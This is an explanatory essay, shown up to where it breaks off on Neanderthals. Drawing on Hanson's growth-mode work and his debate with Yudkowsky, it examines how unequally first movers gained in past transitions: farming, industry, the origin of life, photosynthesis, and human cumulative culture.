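# Takeover by one innovation, and how unequal past technological transitions were

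## What a takeover is, and how to measure who gained

In research on growth, a transition is a change to a new way of growing that raises the long-run growth rate. Examples are the shift from foraging to farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution. Every transition starts with a first mover, the group that has the new way of growing before others do. The first mover's descendants may then replace nearly everyone else, or the others may learn the same methods and keep their place. A takeover is an outcome in which one group's descendants or power come to dominate nearly the whole field.

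Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, put the question in this form in two blog posts in June 2008, *History of Transition Inequality* and *Outside View of Singularity*. He thought the first mover's advantage had shrunk with each transition and wanted to know what that implied for machine intelligence.

### Growth modes

The question builds on an idea that Hanson had worked out ten years earlier, the growth mode, which is a long period in which population or output doubles at a roughly steady pace. The doubling time is how long one doubling takes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) looked for a small number of steady growth rates that would describe 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred output from population. For most of history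 people lived near subsistence, so more output mainly meant more people.

Hanson tried two models. The first adds several exponential curves, so the slow old economy and the fast new one grow independently, and the new one eventually becomes larger. The second lets them interact by combining an old economy *x* and a new one *y* as (*x*^a + *y*^a)^(1/a), a form economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With *a* = 1, this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the switch from old to new sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very gradual. Ten years later, *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article Hanson wrote for engineers in IEEE Spectrum, gave rounded figures.

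| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum of exponentials | Doubling time, CES model | Rounded figure (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 15 years |

On the rounded figures, farming sped up growth by a factor of about 250 and industry by about 60. The two models differ on industry because in the CES model the world is still in the middle of a slow changeover, with its midpoint in 2020 and the full speed of the new mode yet to come. Hanson preferred that model, but its 6.3-year doubling time is a projection, while the plain sum's 15 years describes measured growth. But the plain sum needs an extra term, with a doubling time of 58 years from about 1730, that corresponds to no obvious way of life and seems to be there only to smooth the path into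 industry.

The fitted value of *a* is also much higher for farming (2.4) than for industry (0.094). Hanson interprets this to mean that farming displaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farms with better tools.

The foraging figure is easy to reproduce. The population grew from about 10,000 early humans two million years ago to about 4 million just before farming began. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. But this is an average between two endpoints, so it cannot show that growth was steady, and part of the increase came from people spreading into empty continents. Hanson himself, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the data for the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

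A rival description is that growth accelerated more or less continuously, without distinct modes. David Roodman modelled the same history for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, using an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to output raised to some power *B*. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman's estimate of *B* for the period since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55. But he concedes, in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's review *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that the accelerations may have come in episodes. When he fitted his model to the data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level. He also doubts that elaborate mathematics can extract much from such poor data.

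We can mostly work out who gained without settling the dispute, because a first mover only needs to have grown faster than its neighbours for a while, and that can happen on either description. But if growth accelerated smoothly, the transition has no clear beginning, so it is hard to say how long anyone's head start lasted.

### Displacement and copying

A new way of growing can spread by displacement, in which the people who have it multiply and replace others, or by copying, in which others learn it and survive. Hanson's argument in *Outside View of Singularity* depends on this distinction. When lineages cannot share information, a useful discovery becomes common mainly through displacement. The better they can share it, the less the discoverers displace others.

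Displacement does not require war, or even contact. Suppose that one tenth of the people in some country live in a valley and take up farming, while the other nine tenths forage in the hills. Give each side Hanson's doubling time, and suppose that they never mix and that both have land to spare. The odds, meaning the ratio of valley people to hill people, start at 1 to 9 and after *t* years have grown by a factor of

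2^(*t*/900 − *t*/230,000).

The second term hardly matters, so the odds double about every 900 years. After about 2,900 years they reach 1 to 1, and the valley people are half the population. After another 2,900 years they are nine tenths of it. The hill population has stayed the same size throughout, and its share has fallen only because the valley population grew.

If the hill people learn to farm after 900 years, the odds will have doubled once by then, to 2 to 9, and the valley people will be 18% of the population. Both groups then grow at the same rate, so the share stays at 18% permanently. The 900 years are the copying lag, the time between the first mover's start and when its rivals have an equivalent. In this simplified case, the lag and the difference in growth rates determine the outcome.

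In real cases, farmers want the foragers' land, which makes displacement faster than the formula predicts. Farmers and foragers also intermarry, so a population can be partly displaced and partly converted. The historical question is therefore usually how much of each happened.

### Two senses of "variance"

"Variance" can mean two things here. One is the spread of outcomes, or how unequally the competing groups fare within one transition. Hanson used the word in this sense in November 2008, when he wrote of "variance in competitor success" in an exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The other meaning is contingency, or how different the result could have been if the same transition had run again from the same start.

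The Industrial Revolution can't be rerun, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran several copies of a small music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people on a website. Some participants chose what to download without knowing what others had chosen. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started from zero. The researchers measured inequality by how far apart the songs' market shares were within a world, and unpredictability by how much the same song's share differed between worlds.

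Both kinds of variance went up when people could see the counts, and went up further when the page ranked songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The two kinds of variance rose together in this market, but they don't have to in general.

Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, argued that the question of why England industrialised before France has no answer, because the evidence consists of a single event. If the date of the decisive inventions in cotton spinning (Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Arkwright's water frame) depended on both economic conditions and chance, one observation is not enough to separate the two. Walsall, a minor football club, once beat the much stronger Arsenal 2–0, but that does not show that Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches. Crafts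 treated the question of why the revolution came in the eighteenth century at all as a separate one. He suggested that, seen from 1700, it may have been almost certain that somebody in Europe would make the inventions before 1800.

So the identity of the winner may have been highly contingent while the transition itself was hardly contingent at all. Neither determines the spread. If the loser of the race could copy the winner within a few decades, the spread between the two countries would be small even if who came first was contingent. The reverse happens if the valley is the only place with wild grasses that people can domesticate and the hill people never learn to farm. Every rerun then ends with the valley people far ahead, so the spread is huge and there is almost no contingency.

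Not everyone accepts luck as the explanation for England's lead. The economic historian Joel Mokyr describes Crafts's paper as only partly tongue in cheek, and holds that British leadership remains central to understanding what happened. That disagreement is about contingency, but variance here mainly means the spread of outcomes, which, unlike contingency, can be measured from the one history we have.

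### What to count

The most obvious measure of gain is descendants, which Hanson used in *History of Transition Inequality*. But that measure is ambiguous. If everyone alive had one great-grandparent from the valley and seven from the hills, everyone would be descended from the valley people, but on average only an eighth of each person's genome would come from them. Geneticists use that fraction, the ancestry share, which is a much safer measure wherever groups have intermarried.

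Territory is easier to trace archaeologically than descent, because tools and crops leave evidence where genomes do not survive. But pots and seeds can travel without people, so a farming culture could have spread across a continent either because other groups copied it or because farmers displaced them. Output, the value of the goods and services a group produces, tracks population closely as long as people live near subsistence. In the last century or two, however, wealth has grown faster than population, as Hanson noted in 1998. Counting descendants therefore measures success fairly well in the farming era but poorly in the industrial era.

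A group can also gain power, the ability to decide what happens to others. A reader of Hanson's post objected that inequality of power was what really counted, though the notion is vague. The valley people could remain a tenth of the population forever and still tax the other nine tenths. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the first molecule that copied itself, asking in what sense it "took over the world". It didn't do so by weight, since the Earth's crust far outweighs all living things. He answered that the whole later course of events came to depend on that molecule and on hardly anything else nearby. That is a claim about influence on the future, which a census can't measure.

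Whatever one counts, there remains the arithmetic of "how much". The valley people went from 10% of the population to 50%. Their share multiplied by 5. Their odds went from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, and so multiplied by 9. Both figures are correct, and they drift apart as the group grows:

| Valley people's share | Share multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 5 | 9 |
| 50% to 90% | 1.8 | 9 |
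| 90% to 98.8% | 1.1 | 9 |

Each row takes 2,900 years and reflects the same growth advantage. The odds rise by the same factor each time, but the advantage seems to fade when measured by share, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

Hanson's figures for industry show how much the result can depend on these choices. He put Western Europe at about 18% of world population in 1500 and about 4% in 2008, and thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive in 2008 descended from the Western Europeans of 1500. The region's share fell by more than three quarters if we count residents, but may have risen if we count descendants. He gave the gain as a factor of less than 2.5, but a rise from 18% to 50% is a factor of 2.8 in share and 4.6 in odds. He added that the gain in output was larger still.

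### Who the rivals are

How much an innovator gained depends on whom it is compared with. Suppose the valley holds ten villages of equal size. One invents farming, and the other nine copy it almost at once. Over the next 2,900 years, the inventors' village grows from 1% of the country's population to 5%, but it remains a tenth of the valley's. The first mover gained nothing relative to its neighbours, though the ratio of the valley's population to the hills' rose ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1.

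The unit of competition is the level at which gains are compared. *Outside View of Singularity* makes the same observation about industry. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained considerably more on everyone outside it. Hanson does not always use the same unit. He follows lineages in his history of transitions, but in a later post, *Flexible Law Wins*, he describes places as gaining by being first. The population figures show that Western Europe's record as a lineage is rather different from its record as a place.

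A group's starting size also limits how many times its share can multiply. A region that starts with 18% of the world's people can multiply its share by at most 5.6, at which point it has everyone. A lineage that starts as one individual in a million can multiply its share half a million times and still be only half of the population. Hanson's comparison runs from a probably tiny first lineage of multicellular organisms to the whole of Western Europe, so the measured gain was bound to fall somewhat even if the underlying advantage had never changed. Odds have no such limit, so it is useful to report them alongside shares when the cases differ this much in scale.

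## Single origins in the history of life

Every known organism descends from one ancestral population, so life looks like the most complete takeover on record. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Hanson cited life as an innovation whose competitors fared very unequally, since no trace of any other form of life seems to remain on Earth. Yudkowsky counted only two takeovers in history, life and the human brain.

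### The first replicator

Yudkowsky's *The First World Takeover* (2008) describes a universe in which nothing could build on an earlier success for about nine billion years. A star that burned unusually long did not make the next star burn longer. How common something was depended only on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. This changed with the first replicator, a molecule or ring of chemicals that produced copies of itself.

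In his example, such a pattern had a probability of 10^−30 of forming by chance. Ten billion copies would make it 10^10 times more common, but still extremely rare. The errors in the copies mattered much more. A few of the faulty copies replicated better than the original, became common, and produced errors of their own. This was natural selection, and nothing else at the time accumulated improvements.

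The first replicator made up 100% of the world's replicators on the day it formed, and its descendants have presumably made up 100% ever since. Its share could not grow, so its success can't be measured on the same scale as that of farmers, who outgrew foragers. Yudkowsky thought it more accurate to say that evolution took over than that the first replicator did, because the original pattern is long gone.

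All this assumes that there were no failed rivals. Yudkowsky thought rivals unlikely because, if replicators formed easily, life would be common around other stars. Readers replied that the sky could look empty because some later step, such as intelligence, is rare. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate by the palaeontologists Raup and Valentine that life could have started at least ten times with only one line surviving.

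### The last universal common ancestor

Biologists can't reconstruct the first replicator, but they can infer some things about a much later organism, the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA. The family tree of all living cells first divides at LUCA, into bacteria and archaea, which are both single cells without a nucleus.

In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) estimate that this ancestor (LUCA) lived about 4.2 billion years ago. They dated it with five pairs of genes produced by duplications before LUCA. Every later split in the tree of life appears twice, once in each copy, so each fossil of known age constrains the dates in two places. They also compared 700 genomes to estimate the probability that LUCA had each gene family, allowing for genes that moved between lineages. From this they inferred a genome encoding about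 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria have. Only 399 gene families reached a probability of 75% and occur in both bacteria and archaea, so the size of the genome is easier to estimate than its contents.

This organism probably lived among other microbes and viruses. It seems to have carried parts of the CRISPR-Cas system, which bacteria use against viruses, so viruses probably already existed. It also seems to have had the chemistry to make acetate from hydrogen and carbon dioxide. If it lived that way, its waste would have fed other microbes. If it lived on organic compounds instead, something else had to produce them. *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, a commentary on this work, questions whether the evidence can yet settle which it was. Both possibilities imply neighbours, but that is still an inference from one organism's genes. Moody and colleagues accept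 that the neighbours can't be reconstructed, because they left no known descendants.

Others see LUCA as far more primitive. Weiss, Preiner and colleagues (2018), in *The last universal common ancestor between ancient Earth chemistry*, place it at the onset of Darwinian evolution, which would leave much less time for many rivals to develop.

If other lineages lived alongside LUCA, its descendants replaced them all, but not necessarily because they had a better way of growing. As Hanson noted at the start of *History of Transition Inequality*, ordinary ups and downs in success eventually make most lineages extinct. If no new ones start, a single lineage can end up as the ancestor of all the survivors even if it was no better than the others. LUCA and the other lineages may also have all descended from the same first replicator. The others would then have died out in a later contest among living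 things, which does not count against Yudkowsky's account of how life began.

The replacement may also have been incomplete, since some of the lost lineages could have passed genes to LUCA's descendants before dying out. *Looking for the Last Universal Common Ancestor (LUCA)* mentions the more radical possibility that LUCA was a population of early organisms exchanging genes. In that case, innovations would have been shared across the population, and there would have been no single winner.

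### Photosynthesis

Oxygen-producing photosynthesis apparently evolved only once, in the ancestors of today's cyanobacteria. Oxygen became a permanent part of the atmosphere no later than 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago.

Plants and algae acquired oxygen-producing photosynthesis from cyanobacteria rather than evolving it again. More than a billion years ago, one of their ancestors took in a living cyanobacterium, whose descendants became chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light. This falls somewhere between displacement and copying, because the hosts acquired the innovation by absorbing an organism that already had it. The cyanobacterium's descendants now live in every green leaf, but the host lineage also thrived and includes more than 500,000 species of land plants. Organisms that live without oxygen survived too, in places such as marine sediments. Mills and colleagues stress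 that oxygen added new habitats to the old ones, so cyanobacteria did not take over completely, even though their innovation transformed the whole atmosphere.

Living off light in any form has arisen exactly twice. Plants and cyanobacteria use chlorophyll, while many ocean microbes use a simpler protein called rhodopsin, which contains the pigment retinal. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, asked why there was never a third. They described the energy that a system delivers per unit of protein as

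*F* = *V* × *L* / (*K* + *L*),

where *L* is the light intensity, *V* is the output when light is unlimited, and *K* is the intensity at which output reaches half of *V*. In dim light *F* is roughly (*V*/*K*) × *L*, so the ratio of *V* to *K* decides which system does better. In bright light *F* approaches *V*.

Chlorophyll systems have many pigments and get more energy out of each photon, so they outperform rhodopsins in dim light. But they need more protein, with a core of at least 150 kilodaltons compared with 26 to 28 for a rhodopsin, and this lowers *V*. In a fuller model that also includes light damage and lets the size of the light-gathering antenna vary, rhodopsins do better above about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, which is well under a tenth of full equatorial sunlight. A newly evolved third system would start out inefficient, so chlorophyll systems would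 outcompete it below that level and rhodopsins would outcompete it above.

Burnetti and colleagues infer that rhodopsin evolved before chlorophyll systems. Chlorophyll systems can use light to build organic matter from carbon dioxide, which rhodopsins can't, so even a crude early version had a use in which rhodopsin didn't compete with it. An established innovation seems to block only later ones that do the same job.

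The calculation makes this kind of blocking plausible, and the crossover is close to the light level at which rhodopsin becomes more common than chlorophyll in the ocean. But the calculation can't show that a third system ever arose and failed.

### Complex cells and many-celled bodies

Animals, plants and fungi all consist of eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and other internal compartments. The first such cell most likely arose when a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon. All living eukaryotes descend from one common ancestor. The oldest fossils with eukaryote-like features are about 1.65 billion years old, but the oldest that clearly belong to the living group are about 1.05 billion years old.

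Some of the earlier fossils may therefore come from extinct relatives, or even from separate unions of other bacteria and archaea. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij raised the second possibility in 2006. The biologists Booth and Doolittle later made a similar suggestion, but they called it "ecologically naive" to think that the ancestors of living eukaryotes had driven these near-relatives to extinction. In any case, eukaryotes did not displace the simpler bacteria and archaea, which are still everywhere.

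Multicellularity, by contrast, has evolved dozens of times. At least four living groups besides animals have large, complex bodies, including land plants, kelp and some fungi. Animals are unusual in that their cells can swallow other cells, whereas plant and fungal cells have walls that prevent it. It is unclear why large bodies made of cells that can swallow others have only one surviving origin.

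*History of Transition Inequality* nevertheless treats multicellularity as a case of "huge inequality", in which the first lineage came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth, if not its mass. A commenter under the post objected that multicellular organisms dominate only the tiny fraction of life that humans find interesting to look at, which implies that microbes dominate the rest. This is easy to accept if we count individuals, but less clear by weight, since forests are multicellular. Neither Hanson nor the commenter gave figures.

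The many origins of multicellularity are a bigger problem for Hanson's example. The success of multicellular organisms is the combined success of many lineages that evolved the same innovation independently, so it can't be used to measure what any one first mover gained. Animals alone would make a better example, but their competitors would then include plants and fungi, which they did not displace.

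### Improbable, blocked or lost

An innovation may appear to have only one origin for any of three reasons. It may have been so improbable that it happened only once. It may have been fairly easy, but the first lineage to have it prevented later ones from becoming established, which biologists call incumbency or a priority effect. Or it may have happened several times, and the other lineages died out without leaving a trace.

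The case for improbability goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's life of about ten billion years. He saw no reason for the typical time it takes intelligent observers to evolve to match the lifetime of a star. If that time were much shorter, we ought to find ourselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that it was probably much longer, and that our ancestors got through one or two "hard steps" unusually fast. The chance of completing *n* equally hard steps by time *t* grows as *t*^*n*, so even on the few planets where observers evolve, they tend to appear late.

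Later authors looked for the hard steps among apparently unique innovations. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans. The model predicts that hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, and these candidates are, with an average gap of about 0.84 billion years.

Mills and colleagues argue that changes in the environment could explain the dates equally well. Eukaryotes needed some oxygen to evolve, though probably no more than 0.4% of today's level. Humans need more than half of today's level, which the atmosphere has held reliably for only about the last 400 million years. Each innovation might have evolved without much difficulty once conditions allowed it. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and their alternative works only if the environmental changes were themselves likely.

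The idea that incumbents prevent new origins goes back at least to Darwin. He suggested in a letter that new life does not arise today because any promising matter would be "instantly devoured or absorbed". An innovation can also destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen.

Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, argued that innovations can seem unique because other instances of them were lost. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he reviewed 23 supposedly unique innovations, including the genetic code, sex and feathers. He found that supposedly unique innovations were significantly more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old. He also looked at groups that had each evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently.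 Between half and three quarters of those with a fossil record had five or fewer species, and groups that small can easily vanish.

The age pattern is what we would expect if evidence disappears over time. But some innovations had to come early because later ones depend on them. Feathers, for example, could not have evolved before the genetic code. A fundamental innovation would therefore be old whether or not it was improbable.

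*Paulinella*, an amoeba alive today, makes the argument from loss more convincing. About 90 to 140 million years ago it took in a cyanobacterium, independently of the plants, and began to live off light. Only three photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would recognise their fossils as a second origin. *Paulinella* also shows that incumbents do not always keep newcomers out.

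We can't determine which explanation is right from the surviving lineage alone. Suppose an innovation arises at random, at a constant rate, and we could exist only if at least one lineage with it survived. The chance of finding exactly one surviving lineage is then as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

| Situation | Origins expected over Earth's history | Chance of finding exactly one surviving lineage |
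|---|---|---|
| Improbable innovation, all lineages survive | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| Easy innovation, the first lineage blocks all others | 10 | 100% |
| Easy innovation, each lineage has a 1% chance of surviving | 10 | 95% |
| Easy innovation, all lineages survive | 10 | under 0.1% |

A single lineage is strong evidence against the last situation but hardly distinguishes among the other three, even though the expected number of origins differs by a factor of a thousand.

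How much the first mover gained depends heavily on why only one lineage survived. If the innovation was improbable, its first holder had a very long lead because no rival was likely to find it independently. If the incumbent shut out later rivals, even a short head start could have been decisive, and a rerun of history would probably produce the same innovation in a different lineage. If the other lineages died out by chance, being first may have brought no advantage. Hanson's observation that no other form of life has left a trace is compatible with all three explanations.

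Other planets could provide evidence that is unavailable on Earth. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on older Earth-like planets if none of the steps was improbable, and astronomers may soon be able to check this with telescopes. Finding many such atmospheres would be strong evidence that the evolution of photosynthesis was not improbable, but it would not show whether other lineages on Earth were blocked from evolving it, evolved it and died out, or never began to.

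## Human culture and the replacement of other humans

Yudkowsky counted the human brain as the second takeover in history, after life itself. His claim covers two separate contests. Over several million years, the human lineage gained a lead over chimpanzees and all other animals. Much later, *Homo sapiens* replaced Neanderthals, Denisovans and other kinds of human, who also had large brains and made skilful stone tools. Whatever gave humans the lead over chimpanzees may not explain why the other humans disappeared.

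### Culture that accumulates

Most explanations of the human lead start from culture, meaning whatever individuals learn from other members of their species by imitation or teaching. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) notes that many animals have culture in this sense. In cumulative culture, a narrower idea, each generation inherits a stock of skills, improves some of them and passes on the result, until people can do things that none of them could have invented alone. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, because each improvement stays in place while later ones build on it.

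Hafting, the fixing of a stone blade to a handle, is an example. The maker has to prepare the blade, the handle and usually an adhesive before joining them. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, hafting would be extremely hard to learn just by watching, and it probably took several generations to develop.

The ratchet depends as much on keeping skills as on inventing them. Suppose that each generation adds *g* new skills and fails to pass on a fraction *l* of its existing ones. The stock stops growing at *g*/*l* skills, where gains and losses balance. A population that adds one skill per generation and loses half its stock each time levels off at two skills. If it loses one skill in twenty, it levels off at 20, and if it loses one in a hundred, at 100. The populations in these three cases are equally inventive and differ only in how well they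 teach and copy skills.

It isn't clear that any other animal has such a ratchet. *Complexity and technological evolution* cites a review that covered chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, macaques and crows and found the evidence inconclusive.

### One innovation or many

Under the formula, a small improvement in copying could open a large gap. That helps with a puzzle from *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for his debate with Hanson. A sceptic notes that the early human lineage shares 95% of its genome with chimpanzees, and concludes that chimpanzees should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer replies that the returns on a more complex brain may be discontinuous. Learning might compound during childhood, for example, or one missing part might make the difference between walking and flying. But he admits that the causes are hard to separate.

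In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky guessed that many improvements separated humans from chimpanzees, each leading to the next in what he calls a cascade. Chimpanzees can model the minds of others to some extent. In the human line this ability led to better models of oneself, which supported recursion (thoughts embedded in other thoughts), which made language possible. Language brought politics, and politics favoured people who could outwit their rivals. In chimpanzees the cascade never started. Natural selection never sped up, but each change made another possible, so from a distance the result looks like a jump. Yudkowsky offers this sequence only as a guess, since there is little fossil evidence for the order of events.

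Hanson did not try to identify the crucial change, which he called "the key human brain innovation (whatever that was)" in *History of Transition Inequality*. He put more weight on what communities do with their brains. Elsewhere in the debate, he wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of makers and users.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, applies similar reasoning to human origins. The first humans presumably had about the same potential as we do to learn modern language, science and mathematics, but nobody could learn these without a culture to teach them. On this view, humans' lead over chimpanzees opened gradually and has been widening faster in recent centuries.

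The two accounts are compatible, since a cascade of changes in the brain may have made accurate copying possible and communities may then have produced most of the later advances. They differ on how much of the gap between humans and other apes existed before culture did. A chimpanzee that grows up among people never learns mathematics, so the brain matters. But human foragers 100,000 years ago had almost no mathematics, so a human brain was not enough on its own.

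### When tools outran individual invention

Stone tools give a rough date for the start of cumulative culture. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make tools from different periods. They then estimated how complex a tool could become without cumulative culture, using the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, tools that inexperienced people made in experiments, and the results of striking flakes off stones at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the figures.

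| Period | Steps in making a tool | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | overlaps and slightly exceeds it |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | far exceeds it at the upper end |

After 600,000 years ago, the maximum number of steps in making a tool rose sharply but the minimum hardly increased, so people went on making simple tools alongside the complicated ones. If a tool takes 18 steps and no untrained person gets beyond six or seven, its maker almost certainly learned from others.

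The test is less reliable for showing that cumulative culture was absent. A tool made in five steps may still have come from a long tradition, and wooden or leather equipment from these periods has mostly rotted away. The beginners in the experiments had grown up surrounded by modern technology, which may have set the baseline too high. Improvement also doesn't always add steps. *Complexity and technological evolution* questions the common assumption that technology grows more complex as it accumulates. For these reasons, 600,000 years ago is best read as the latest likely date for the start of cumulative culture.

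Other finds are consistent with a date around then. People were regularly controlling fire by the Middle Pleistocene (about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago), and they built wooden structures from logs they had cut with hafted tools. Handaxes from Jaljulia in Israel required careful preparation before the final flakes were removed, and *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* (2025) interprets them as signs of cumulative culture.

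Toolmaking is much older. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* assumes that the earliest members of the human lineage could use tools about as well as chimpanzees, and estimates that the Oldowan, a long-lived tradition of flaked stone tools, began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in the dates of African Oldowan sites and found none long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge and had to reinvent it. This fits a single unbroken tradition, though it can't rule out local losses. If so, our ancestors passed on toolmaking for more than two million years without adding much to it, which in terms of the formula means that they had a stock of skills but lost skills nearly as fast as they gained them.

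The later rise was sudden only on a scale of hundreds of thousands of years. It also began long before *Homo sapiens*, whose oldest fossils date from around 300,000 years ago. The genetic evidence doesn't point to one small group in Africa that became modern and then spread. *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* (2023) found that a model in which all present-day people come from a single uniform population that expanded fitted the data poorly. Models with several connected populations did better. We can't tell from ancestry how those populations behaved, but this evidence removes one reason to expect a single moment of invention.

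Neanderthals and modern humans diverged about 500,000 years ago. If cumulative culture began before then, as Paige and Perreault think possible, Neanderthals inherited it too.

### Why other animals could not copy it

Chimpanzees lived alongside the human lineage in Africa throughout this period and gained nothing from its discoveries. In a discussion with Yudkowsky under *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson attributed this to species boundaries, which he called "pretty hard boundaries" to useful genetic information. Once early humans had stumbled on the crucial changes in the brain, they could not pass them to chimpanzees, so the changes could spread only as humans multiplied. He thought that differences of language and custom only slowed copying between humans.

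In principle, chimpanzees might have benefited without copying anything. The sceptic in the dialogue argues that humans should have traded ideas with them because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is worse at everything. The believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth.

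Yudkowsky did not dispute the barrier, but he objected that Hanson treated a better brain like a better tool. Nobody can pick up a bigger prefrontal cortex the way they can pick up somebody else's tool. He added that people could now deliberately move human genes into chimpanzees, but only because they had first gained an enormous technological lead. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky still had to show why such a barrier would exist for artificial intelligence, the actual subject of their debate.

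The species barrier explains why chimpanzees could not acquire the human changes, but not why they failed to evolve similar ones. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has suggested that most species face a start-up problem. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and an animal that learns alone soon reaches the point where the benefits of a larger brain don't justify the extra energy. They would if the animal could learn many skills from others, such as cooking and hunting techniques, but such a stock of skills can't build up until there are brains capable of maintaining it. Some unusual combination of circumstances presumably got our ancestors past this point. If Henrich is right, the human lineage had a very long lead because the start was improbable, and the species barrier then kept other species from acquiring the human changes.

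### What humans gained on other mammals

Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that people make up a little over a third of the total weight of mammals, livestock about 60% and wild mammals only about 4%. According to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, they also concluded that large land mammals, including people and livestock, now weigh about 4.5 times as much in total as before the great extinctions of the last ice age. The total rose from about 0.04 to 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon. The present-day figure is fairly solid, but the older one depends on guesses about how densely extinct animals lived.

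On this measure, nearly all of the human gain came after farming began. At today's average weight, the roughly 4 million people alive just before farming would have made up less than 0.1 per cent of the earlier 0.04 billion tonnes. By then, cumulative culture had let humans spread to almost every habitable region, and may have helped to wipe out many large animals, but humans were still a rare species. Cattle, pigs and other livestock make up the largest share of mammal weight today, and they prospered without copying any human innovation.

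Chimpanzees still live in African forests, so Hanson's remark during the debate that humans "displaced chimps" is too strong if it means that humans replaced them everywhere. Humans gained power over chimpanzees more completely than they replaced them, but the other kinds of human did disappear.

### Leaving Africa

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. Much less is known about the Denisovans, their relatives further east, whom geneticists discovered in 2010 from DNA in a finger bone found in Denisova Cave in Siberia. According to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024), the ancestors of today's non-Africans left Africa sometime between about 60,000 and 40,000 years ago.

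The ancestors of today's non-Africans were not the first *Homo sapiens* to leave Africa. Archaeologists have found older modern human remains outside the continent, but Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* that remains more than about 50,000 years old must belong to other populations. Some of these may have left Africa separately, and others may have split off early from the ancestors of today's non-Africans. This agrees with Hanson's 2008 statement that later waves of explorers almost completely displaced earlier ones, although "displaced" assumes that the earlier groups were still there when the later ones arrived.

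Even within the main dispersal, many groups left no descendants. Sümer and colleagues studied the bones of six people who lived about 45,000 years ago near Ranis in Germany. They found that a woman whose skull came from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, about 230 kilometres away, was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of them. Finding such close relatives that far apart suggests that the population was tiny. The team estimated that it had about 300 breeding members, based on long stretches of DNA that were identical on both copies of the genome. No later population seems to descend from it.

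The same is true, or nearly true, of most other people from this period whose genomes we have. Before the work at Ranis, researchers had genomes of modern humans more than 40,000 years old from five sites. Only the individual from Tianyuan in China clearly belonged to a population ancestral to people living today. Those from Siberia, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechia contributed little or no ancestry to living people. All of them were *Homo sapiens* and presumably had the abilities of the species, so belonging to the species that survived did not guarantee descendants.

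### What remains of the other humans

For decades, the main rival theories were that modern humans evolved together across several continents, or that they came out of Africa and replaced everyone else. The Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes published in 2010 showed a small amount of interbreeding with modern humans. Geneticists now speak of "leaky replacement", as *Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history* recounts.

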